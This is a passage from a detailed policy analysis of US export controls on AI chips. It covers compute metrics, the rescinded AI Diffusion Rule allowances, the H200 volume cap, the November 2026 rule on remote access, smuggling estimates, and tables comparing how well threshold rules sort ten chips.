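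The volume condition works like performance density for a whole building, and a builder can likewise avoid it by adding space. At a height of 6.5 feet, 41,600 cubic feet covers 6,400 square feet of floor. If a company allowed about 35 square feet for each server with eight H100s, the system would stay just below the limit however many servers it had. Extra floor space and longer cables cost much less than idle silicon.

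An exporter also has to know what the customer plans to build, which is hard to find out when chips are sold through distributors. BIS kept the definition when it changed the chip thresholds in 2023. The government gave concern about Chinese supercomputers as its reason for restricting the H20 in April 2025.

### Allowances for countries and companies

The AI Diffusion Rule was the most ambitious attempt to count compute. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published in the last days of the Biden administration, required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country. BIS reasoned that training the most capable models takes large clusters of chips, so it could influence where developers train those models by controlling where the clusters go. It also cited reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in unrestricted countries.

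The rule divided the world into three groups. Close allies faced few limits, while China and other arms-embargoed countries could expect refusals. Most countries were in the middle group, and each received an allowance of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 49,900 H100s.

Companies could get separate allowances by meeting security requirements and becoming validated end users. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that chips licensed to a company before it gained this status counted against the host country's allowance. The company then received its own allowance in that country, and its later chips counted against that instead. This company allowance would have risen to about 5.06 billion TPP by the end of 2027, or roughly 320,000 H100s. A country could therefore host several times its national allowance if enough companies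 qualified.

Companies from the United States and close allies could apply for a broader status, with limits set as percentages of a company's computing power instead of fixed amounts. The main limit was that such a company could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the group of allied countries, and it still appeared in an August 2026 copy of the regulations on the website CustomsMobile. The total included chips owned by the company's parent companies and subsidiaries. A relative limit grows with the company, so BIS would not have had to revise it as chips improved, but the company had to know how much compute its whole corporate group owned.

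Small orders did not need a licence. According to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, a notice to exporters, an end user outside China and the other embargoed countries could receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year under a licence exception. The government added a code to its export filing system so that companies could mark these shipments. The limit allowed 1,699 H100s, which is 83% of the number of H800s on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model, and the two chips have the same TPP. The notice nevertheless describes the quantity as well below what the most advanced models need. These orders did not count towards the country allowance, so a hundred front companies in one country could have bought more than three times that allowance without a licence.

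Companies never had to follow this system. They were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations until BIS rescinded it in November 2026.

### Industry's objections to quotas

Chip companies had opposed the allowances from the start. In April 2025 comments, SIA (2025) objected that BIS had developed a complex global system without formally consulting industry. It called the rule "poorly calibrated" and warned that it could weaken American leadership. It also rejected as "simply incorrect" BIS's claim that the rule would address only the most serious risks and leave the vast majority of AI technology alone.

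In the rule, which came before these comments, BIS described a year of work with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, the intelligence agencies and technical experts. That does not answer the complaint about consulting companies, but BIS did give companies 120 days to study the rule and comment before they had to comply. It also set allowances for three years to make planning easier, but gave no figures for later years because technology and security needs were changing.

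Both sides were partly right about the size of the limits. An exemption for 1,699 H100s per customer per year covers most hospitals, universities and ordinary businesses. But a national allowance of 49,900 H100s is small for a country that wants to host a large AI company, and one big cloud provider could use it up. The allowance was also the same for every country in the middle group, regardless of the country's size.

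Quotas may also push customers to Huawei. Huawei could not have supplied many of them in 2025, when the US Commerce Department expected it to make at most 200,000 Ascend AI chips. The Ascend 910C has about 80% of the H100's TPP, so this was equal to about 160,000 H100s, or the allowances of three countries, and Chinese customers wanted those chips too. The risk increases as Chinese production grows. AI Frontiers' estimate for memory, though very uncertain, implies about 600,000 Chinese chips comparable to the H100 in 2026.

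### A cap tied to American sales

When BIS opened the way for H200 sales to China in January 2026, it combined technical limits on each chip with a cap on volume. The aggregate TPP of a product shipped to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the aggregate TPP of the same product shipped to customers in the United States for use there. Because the cap compares chips with the same TPP, the exporter can just count them. If Nvidia has shipped a million H200s to American customers for use in the United States, it may ship up to 500,000 to China and Macau.

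The maker knows both numbers, so the cap is easy to calculate. The cap also adjusts automatically, so a company can't build up a large Chinese business in a chip that Americans don't buy, or serve China first when chips are scarce.

However, the cap doesn't limit China to a fixed share of American computing power. Suppose American customers bought a million H200s and five million B300s. China's allowance of 500,000 H200s would be less than 3% of the American total of 18.7 million H100 equivalents. If Americans had bought only the H200s, the same allowance would be 50% of the total. Each product also has its own allowance, so AMD's MI325X adds to what China can buy. The cap doesn't count Chinese production, smuggled chips or rented compute.

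It has had little effect so far because few licensed H200s have reached China. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that the H200 policy still increases the number of powerful chips available to China and is hard to enforce.

### The rolling technical threshold

In August 2025, the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) published a letter from its chairman, John Moolenaar, to the Secretary of Commerce. He argued that earlier policy had focused too much on particular kinds of chip and risked "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips".

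Moolenaar proposed two limits. The first was a "rolling technical threshold" for individual chips, which BIS would set slightly above the best chip that China could make in commercially useful quantities. BIS would define the threshold using TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth, and update it each year from an assessment by the intelligence agencies. The second limit would keep China's aggregate compute at or below 10% of the American total, counting both Chinese production and imported chips. BIS would consider the remaining room under this cap when deciding on licences. The aim was to keep Chinese customers dependent on American hardware without letting them catch up.

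By the letter's figures, a 10% ceiling would leave room for roughly 1.2 million imported chips. American companies were deploying about 14 million AI chips in 2025, so the ceiling would be 1.4 million, including Huawei's 200,000. This estimate counts all chips equally, although the American ones were probably faster on average. The letter doesn't specify whether the ceiling applies to each year's new chips or to all chips in use. Under the first reading, China could stay below 10% every year and still exceed 10% in total if it had bought heavily before.

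The moving limit would be difficult to set even with perfect intelligence, because the four measures can give different results for how much better one chip is than another. The H200's TPP is roughly a quarter higher than that of Huawei's Ascend 910C, a difference some officials might call marginal. But the H200 has about 50% more memory bandwidth, and its performance density is far higher because Huawei's chip needs two large dies. BIS would have to decide whether a chip must satisfy all four limits and how much of an improvement still counts as marginal. Exporters couldn't predict the next year's limits from public information, and China would have a reason to exaggerate what its factories could do.

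The two limits would also move in opposite directions. As Huawei's chips improved, BIS would allow better American chips into China, but growing Chinese production would leave less room for them under the 10% ceiling. If Chinese factories reached that ceiling on their own, American sales would have to stop, but China's total could continue to rise because export licences can limit only imports.

BIS did not adopt the proposal. Like the proposal, the January 2026 rule combines a limit per chip with a relative limit on volume, but its chip limits are fixed and its volume limit depends on American sales instead of total Chinese compute.

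### Rented compute

A Chinese company can use advanced chips without importing them by renting them in a foreign data centre and sending its work over the internet. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing capacity this way was not an export, and confirmed that view in 2014. The Institute for Security and Technology calls remote access a path of least resistance for companies that can't import advanced chips.

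The rule of November 2026 controls the hardware behind the service. In its press release, BIS (2026) says the rule aims to bring remote access closer into line with the controls on physical shipments. A company now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer AI chips under 3A090 if it has "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to supply a significant volume of computing power to certain customers. Those customers are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. In export law, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking how the chips will be used.

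Morrison Foerster explain that "significant" means access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP at a single data centre or across linked data centres. Data centres are linked if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

A data centre reaches this limit with 758 H100s, or with about 215 B300s, which is three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. If TPP keeps growing as fast as the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's GPUs has, about 20 chips will be enough to reach it by 2030. A fixed aggregate limit therefore becomes stricter over time, just like a fixed limit on TPP per chip.

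The limit may still be generous for a patient customer, because TPP measures speed, not the amount of work done. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s. A customer with 757 H100s, one fewer than the limit allows, could do the same work in about five months. A limit on chip-hours would account for this, but the data centre would have to track how long each customer used its chips.

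The counting rules matter for a data centre with several Chinese customers. Suppose ten of them each rent 2 million TPP. If the operator has to add these together, the total is 20 million and the operator needs a licence. If each customer counts separately, none comes near the limit. BIS's explanation refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". The firm lists the threshold and the counting method as key issues for public comments, which BIS will accept until 19 January 2027.

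The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts supplying Chinese companies with more than the limit after it has bought its chips, its owner or operator needs a licence. Operators that exceeded the limit before the rule have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. BIS reviews these applications case by case.

Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show their users, are exempt. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security, but they can run on the same chips as language models. A video platform could rent 5,000 H200s for recommendations and move 1,000 of them to AI training at night, which would exceed the limit by almost a third. The cloud company would notice only if it monitored what its customers' programs did. In his 2025 letter,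 Moolenaar suggested that cloud companies keep a log of every job.

The rule does not cover all compute. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article, that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The chips there never leave the country, so there is no export to license. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clearer authority over remote use. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the House has passed a revised version with bipartisan support, after an earlier one stalled in the Senate. Industry groups and foreign governments oppose such broad powers over a service that crosses borders. Moolenaar welcomed the November rule as an important step (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

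Nvidia introduced its own limit shortly before the rule. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia's cloud partners must keep at least 51% of use non-Chinese. A percentage limit does little to restrict the largest data centres, because one with 100,000 H100s could still rent 49,000 to Chinese customers, about 65 times the quantity at which BIS requires a licence.

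### Small chips and chiplets

Aggregate limits solve the problem that led BIS to measure die area. A quarter of an A100 escapes every threshold in 3A090, but an aggregate limit that included such small chips would count four of them the same as one A100. The number of dies in a package, the size of the cache and the amount of idle silicon would not affect the total. Nobody would have to measure die area or decide whether a stacked layer counts as logic.

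Counting compute across many chips works only if the count includes small chips. The November rule applies to items under 3A090, so the quarter-size chips would still fall outside it, as H20s do. BIS could count every data-centre chip above a TPP threshold such as 300, but operators would then have to keep records of much ordinary equipment. Gaming cards would be even harder to count because shops sell them to anyone, and a room with 2,600 RTX 4090Ds has slightly more than 12 million TPP.

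An aggregate limit would also give buyers a reason to divide their chips between companies or data centres, just as a limit per chip gives designers a reason to divide circuits between chips. Two separate sites with 757 H100s each are both below the November limit, although together they have twice the permitted compute. The provision on linked data centres is meant to prevent this, and Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to check whether BIS might add them together. Separate sites are a handicap for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but they are almost as good as one site for answering users' questions.

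### Finding the chips

A datasheet is enough to work out the TPP of one chip. To know how much compute a country has, a regulator needs to estimate several quantities:

compute in use = legal imports + local production + smuggled chips − chips resold abroad or scrapped

Exporters can report the first of these. The AI Diffusion Rule relied mainly on licences, which show what a buyer may receive. BIS planned to count only from 1 January 2025, so chips that a country had installed earlier would not have used up its allowance. Licence records also don't show when a chip breaks or when its owner sells it.

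Smuggling makes the error much larger. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If they were all H100s, each needing about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, there would be about 1.1 million of them. If they were all B300s, at 2.1 kilowatts each, they would equal about 2.5 million H100s. Either figure would use up most or all of the 1.4 million chips that Moolenaar's ceiling would have allowed in 2025, though his formula did not include smuggled chips.

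Part of the evidence is public. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. Nanos and colleagues explain that China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. This gap alone doesn't prove smuggling, since the trade category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. The prices are better evidence, because servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian figures average $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is typical of AI servers and far above the price of ordinary ones. Nanos and colleagues estimate this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. SemiAnalysis sells data on chip shipments and keeps much of its evidence private, so outsiders can't fully check the 1.5-gigawatt figure.

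The November rule requires licences for advanced chips, in any quantity, going to the five countries that BIS considers diversion risks, including Malaysia and Singapore. It exempts companies with American headquarters if the exporter reports the shipments. BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or stricter licensing. Companies reacted within weeks. According to press reports that Nanos and colleagues cite, Nvidia told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and some data centres with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips.

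These difficulties affect some limits more than others. To cap what one company sells or one data centre rents out, BIS needs only records that the business already has. To cap a whole country's compute, it needs an estimate that could easily be wrong by a million H100s. BIS can more credibly enforce caps on individual companies and data centres, although these are further from what policymakers want to know.

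### One unit for different chips

Two chips with the same TPP count as the same number of H100 equivalents, even if their memory differs. The hypothetical shipment at the start of this section equals 788 H100s in TPP but 1,931 in memory bandwidth, which matters most for generating text for a few users at a time.

| Chip | Number | H100 equivalents by TPP | H100 equivalents by memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
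| H200 | 400 | 400 | 573 |
| B300 | 50 | 177 | 119 |
| H20 | 1,000 | 150 | 1,194 |
| L4 | 500 | 61 | 45 |
| Total | 1,950 | 788 | 1,931 |

The H20s cause most of the difference, since 1,000 of them count as 150 H100s by TPP and 1,194 by memory bandwidth. A country that filled its TPP allowance with memory-heavy chips could serve far more users than you would expect from its TPP total.

A regulator could combine TPP and memory bandwidth into a weighted average, but no set of weights would suit both training and generating text. With equal weights, an H20 would count as 0.67 of an H100, which is too high for training and too low for generating text. Separate limits on each measure would avoid the need for weights. If BIS limited a data centre to the TPP and the memory bandwidth of 758 H100s, an operator with H200s would reach the bandwidth limit after 529 chips, well before the TPP limit. Operators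 could work out both totals from the same inventory.

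## How do the measures sort the same set of chips?

The examples so far have varied from one measure to the next, which makes the measures hard to compare. This section applies every measure to the same ten products: five Nvidia data-centre GPUs (the A100, H100, H20, H200 and B200), AMD's MI325X, the RTX 4090 gaming card, Cerebras's wafer-scale WSE-3, Huawei's Ascend 910C and Intel's Xeon 6980P, a server processor with 128 cores.

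Del Sozzo and colleagues list the B200 and the MI325X as the top data-centre GPUs that Nvidia and AMD released in 2024. The 6980P is from the same series as the two Xeons in the B200 server that TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2025) describes. The Ascend's scores show how a Chinese design fares under the measures, although American licensing can't keep that chip out of China.

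### The specifications

Most of these figures come from the makers' specifications. An "e" marks an estimate.

| Chip | TPP | Applicable die area (mm²) | Performance density | Transistors (billions) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Interconnect bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | 54.2 | 2,039 | 600 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.45 | 80 | 3,350 | 900 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 e | 2.9 e | 80 e | 4,000 | 900 |
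| H200 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.45 | 80 | 4,800 | 900 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 1,600–1,720 e | 21–22.5 e | 208 | 8,000 | 1,800 |
| MI325X | 20,900 | 2,400 e | 8.7 e | 153 | 6,000 | 896 |
| RTX 4090 | 5,280 | 609 | 8.7 | 76.3 | 1,008 | 64 |
| WSE-3 | 253,000 e | 46,225 | 5.5 e | 4,000 | 0 (DRAM) | 300 e |
| Ascend 910C | 12,000 e | 1,330 e | 9.0 e | missing | 3,200 e | 784 e |
| Xeon 6980P | 6,710 e | 2,300 e | 2.9 e | missing | 845 | 768 e |

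Interconnect bandwidth counts traffic in both directions. For the RTX 4090 and the Xeon, it covers only PCIe, the standard connection for expansion cards, so it leaves out the Xeon's links to a second processor.

The B200's TPP is calculated from the 16-bit speed of 2,250 trillion operations per second reported in SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*. Nvidia did not disclose the chip's die area at launch. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* put each of the two dies at over 800 mm², and analysts at xpu.pub assumed 860 mm². The MI325X's area is calculated by assuming eight compute dies of about 115 mm² each and four base dies of about 370 mm² each. All twelve dies count toward the area because they use non-planar transistors.

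The Ascend's figures are less certain. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) reports that the H200 has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than the Ascend 910C, and the table's values for both are calculated from those ratios. The area figure assumes two dies of about 665 mm² each.

Cerebras advertises 125,000 trillion operations per second for the WSE-3, which would mean a TPP of 2 million at 16 bits. But that speed appears to count operations the chip skips because they involve zeros, which TPP excludes. If each of the chip's 900,000 cores performs eight multiply-accumulates per cycle at about 1.1 GHz, its TPP is about 253,000. The WSE-3 keeps its working data in memory on the wafer, so it scores zero on a test of DRAM bandwidth, although the on-wafer memory supplies about 21 million GB/s.

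The Xeon's TPP depends on its clock speed. With each core performing 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle, TPP is about 6,710 at the all-core boost speed of 3.2 GHz and 4,190 at the base speed of 2.0 GHz. The table uses the boost speed, as CSET does.

The RTX 4090, a gaming card, scores higher than the A100 on TPP, performance density and transistor count, so no limit on any one of these measures can restrict the A100 without also restricting the RTX 4090. A limit on memory or interconnect bandwidth can, because the A100 has twice the RTX 4090's memory bandwidth and nine times its interconnect bandwidth.

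The MI325X has almost the same performance density as the RTX 4090, but four times the TPP and six times the memory bandwidth. The B200's density is only 8% to 16% higher than the H100's, although its TPP is more than twice as high. AnandTech points out that Nvidia stayed on a 4-nanometre-class process for the B200, so most of the extra performance comes from its two large dies.

### Which chips each rule would catch

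The comparison uses seven rules:

- **Present test:** a TPP of 4,800 or more. For data-centre chips, also a TPP of at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. A chip counts as caught whether the exporter needs a licence or only has to notify BIS.
- **TPP alone, high limit:** 4,800 or more for any chip.
- **TPP alone, low limit:** 1,600 or more for any chip.
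- **Transistors:** 30 billion or more in the package.
- **Memory bandwidth:** 1,400 GB/s or more to DRAM.
- **Either:** a TPP of 4,800 or more, or a memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more.
- **Both:** a TPP of 4,800 or more and a memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more.

The bandwidth limit comes from the GAIN AI Act, a bill whose text the Senate Banking Committee has posted. The bill combines this limit with those of the present test, and also covers chips with at least 1,100 GB/s of interconnect bandwidth or 1,700 GB/s of memory and interconnect bandwidth together. The bill would cover all ten chips.

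| Chip | Present test | TPP 4,800 | TPP 1,600 | Transistors | Memory bandwidth | Either | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| H100 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| H20 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| H200 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B200 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MI325X | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
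| RTX 4090 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| WSE-3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ascend 910C | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Xeon 6980P | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Caught | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 6 |

The Ascend and the Xeon, whose transistor counts are missing, very likely both exceed 30 billion. To stay below that, the Ascend would need fewer than 23 million transistors per square millimetre and the Xeon fewer than 13 million. Even the V100, from 2017, has 26 million.

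The present test and the high TPP limit give the same results, so the density test makes no difference for these chips. It matters only for chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800, and only the H20 is in that range. If BIS used the Xeon's base speed, the Xeon would be in that range too. The present test would still cover it, because its density would be about 1.8, but a TPP limit of 4,800 would not.

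### Errors under two policy aims

To count errors, a regulator has to decide which chips the policy is meant to restrict. Suppose the first aim is to deny China chips for large-scale training. A chip is a target if a developer with a free choice of hardware might train a large model on a cluster of thousands of them. Seven of the ten chips are targets: the A100, H100, H200, B200, MI325X, WSE-3 and Ascend 910C. The H20 has too little arithmetic performance, the RTX 4090 has slow links and only 24 GB of memory, and the Xeon is poor value for this work.

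The second aim is to deny China chips for large-scale inference. Under this aim, a chip is a target if a company might fill a data centre with it to serve a large model to many users. The same seven chips are targets, and so is the H20.

| Rule | Training: wrongly caught | Training: missed | Training: total errors | Inference: wrongly caught | Inference: missed | Inference: total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
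| Present test | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| TPP 4,800 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| TPP 1,600 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Transistors | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Either | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

For training, the rule that requires both high TPP and high memory bandwidth makes the fewest errors. It correctly leaves out the H20, the RTX 4090 and the Xeon, and misses only the WSE-3. For inference, that rule also misses the H20, and memory bandwidth alone makes the fewest errors. The current test ranks joint second for training but joint last for inference. The low TPP limit, the transistor limit and the "either" rule rise from joint last for training to joint second for inference.

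A regulator who cares much more about missed chips than about lost sales would rank the rules differently. For training, the present test and the high TPP limit miss none of the targets and wrongly catch only two chips. For inference, only the low TPP limit, the transistor limit and the "either" rule miss no targets, and all three catch every chip in the set.

These ten chips illustrate the trade-offs, but they do not establish error rates. They are not a random sample, and most are large AI chips that any sensible rule would catch. All seven rules catch the same six chips, so every difference between the rules comes from the H20, the RTX 4090, the WSE-3 and the Xeon. Only two of the ten chips are harmless under both aims, and the set leaves out the phone and laptop processors that a transistor limit would catch. Weighting the chips by sales would also change the results, since the RTX 4090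 is much more common than the WSE-3.

### How much depends on the labels

The two aims differ only in how they label the H20, so a regulator who considered it a training chip would get the inference results for both aims. Tencent trained a large model on H20s, which gives some support for that label, but better chips were hard to get at the time.

The gaming card is also open to dispute. According to *5G CATS* (2026), US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, on 1 October 2026. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million worth of servers containing RTX 4090s and RTX 5090s, as well as A100s and H100s, reached China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. If the allegation is true, some buyers want gaming cards for uses other than gaming.

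If the RTX 4090 counts as an inference target, the memory bandwidth rule misses two chips instead of one and no longer makes the fewest errors. The low TPP limit, the transistor limit and the "either" rule do, with one error each. The rule that requires both measures makes the most errors, with three.

The labels for the A100 and Huawei's Ascend matter less, because all seven rules catch both chips. Changing either label would add one error to every rule and leave the ranking the same. The Institute for Progress finds that developers have used recent generations of AI chips to train leading models for about four years on average. By that standard the A100, released in 2020, is no longer a training target. The institute also describes the software for Huawei's chips as prone to malfunction, which is a reason to doubt the Ascend's label.

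### How much depends on the thresholds

If the memory bandwidth limit were 3,000 GB/s instead of 1,400, it would no longer catch the A100. It would make three errors for training, among the worst results, and two for inference, where it would only tie for best with several other rules.

BIS also combines TPP and memory bandwidth in its January 2026 test for case-by-case review, but with much higher limits: a TPP of 21,000 and a bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s. Of the ten chips, only the B200 and the WSE-3 exceed these limits. If BIS restricted only chips above them, it would miss five of the seven training targets and six of the eight inference targets. BIS can still refuse a licence for a chip below the limits, so these figures don't show how many of the targets it has let through.

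CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) estimates that China could buy the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s if the government licensed only the H200 and the MI325X, the two chips also subject to its 25% tariff. Licensing every chip that the rule newly allows could raise the total to 2.3 million.

Adding chips from the middle of the performance range would make the density test look more useful. Nvidia's L40, for example, has a TPP of 2,896 and a density of 4.76, according to Goujon and Kleinhans. The present test covers the L40 and Google's TPUv4, both of which a TPP limit of 4,800 would miss.

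### Who can check each figure

| Measure | Chips with a firm figure in the first table | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 7 of 10 | Anyone with a full datasheet, or a testing laboratory |
| Performance density | 4 of 10 | The foundry for area, the designer for TPP |
| Transistor count | 7 of 10 | The foundry, together with the packager |
| Memory bandwidth | 9 of 10 | Anyone with a datasheet, or a testing laboratory |
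| Interconnect bandwidth | 7 of 10 | A testing laboratory, once the rule specifies which links count |

Performance density has the fewest firm figures because it needs both TPP and area. An outsider can measure the area by opening the package, and TechInsights analysed a B200 die taken from a working server. But this requires a finished chip, and the analyst still has to decide which dies count. Counting only the MI325X's compute dies would raise its density from 8.7 to about 23.

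Memory has a similar problem. Del Sozzo and colleagues mostly left the HBM rules out of their analysis because they had no published figures for the die area of packaged HBM. Memory bandwidth figures are easier to find, and an inspector can count the memory stacks. An H100 has five stacks and an H200 has six, according to the Institute for Progress, although both use the same processor die.

BIS chose transistor count for its foundry rule because the foundry and the packager are best placed to check it. Nobody else can easily count transistors, so buyers and customs officers have to rely on published figures. Wccftech lists 208 billion transistors for the B200 but gives no die size.

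Interconnect bandwidth is hard to define, although it is easy to measure. Lockwood lists 18 links of 400 gigabits per second on the B200, which comes to 900 GB/s in each direction. The two-way total of 1,800 GB/s leaves out PCIe, which the January 2026 definition includes. The Xeon's PCIe and memory bandwidth add up to 1,613 GB/s, just below the combined limit in the GAIN AI Act, and counting its links to a second processor would put it over that limit.

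The January rule has the strongest checks on a chip's performance. The laboratory chooses which chips to sample, and the Bureau of Industry and Security can withdraw the laboratory's qualification at any time. CNAS considers the rule's safeguards almost entirely unenforceable, but its objections concern who uses the chips and whether exports reduce supply for American buyers, not the accuracy of the tests.

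### How much a redesign would change the result

The table shows how far a maker would have to cut each chip to escape four of the rules. Under the present test, "escape" means needing neither a licence nor a notification.

| Chip | TPP 4,800 (cut in TPP) | Present test (cut in TPP) | Memory bandwidth (cut in bandwidth) | Transistors (cut in transistor count) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4% | 52% | 31% | 45% |
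| H100 | 70% | 85% | 58% | 63% |
| H20 | None | None | 65% | 63% |
| MI325X | 77% | 82% e | 77% | 80% |
| RTX 4090 | 9% | 9% | None | 61% |

The density test makes the A100 much harder to exempt from export controls. Nvidia could get the chip under the high TPP limit by disabling a few of its cores, but to pass the present test it would have to cut the chip's performance by more than half. The RTX 4090 needs only a 9% performance cut under either rule, because the density limits don't apply to gaming cards.

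TPP is the easiest of these figures to change, since a maker can lower it without changing the die. SemiAnalysis gives three 16-bit speeds for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, depending mostly on power and cooling. They correspond to a TPP of 28,000 for the 700-watt B100, 36,000 for the B200 and 40,000 for the liquid-cooled version, so the lowest is 30% below the highest. Removing memory would bring an H200's bandwidth below 1,400 GB/s only if Nvidia left out five of the six stacks. Nvidia would need a new die to bring the transistor count below 30 billion, because disabled transistors still count.

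The January rule makes it harder to slow a chip down unnoticed. The exporter has to explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch and report the chip's peak power consumption at maximum TPP. If the TPP is unusually low for the chip's silicon and power, officials might suspect that the maker has locked part of its performance.

None of the per-chip limits works well when a maker splits a large chip into smaller ones. Nvidia's proposed B30A has one Blackwell die where the B300 has two, so it has roughly half the TPP, transistors and memory bandwidth, but about the same performance density. The Institute for Progress estimates that a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20% more than a B300 cluster with the same peak performance and memory bandwidth.
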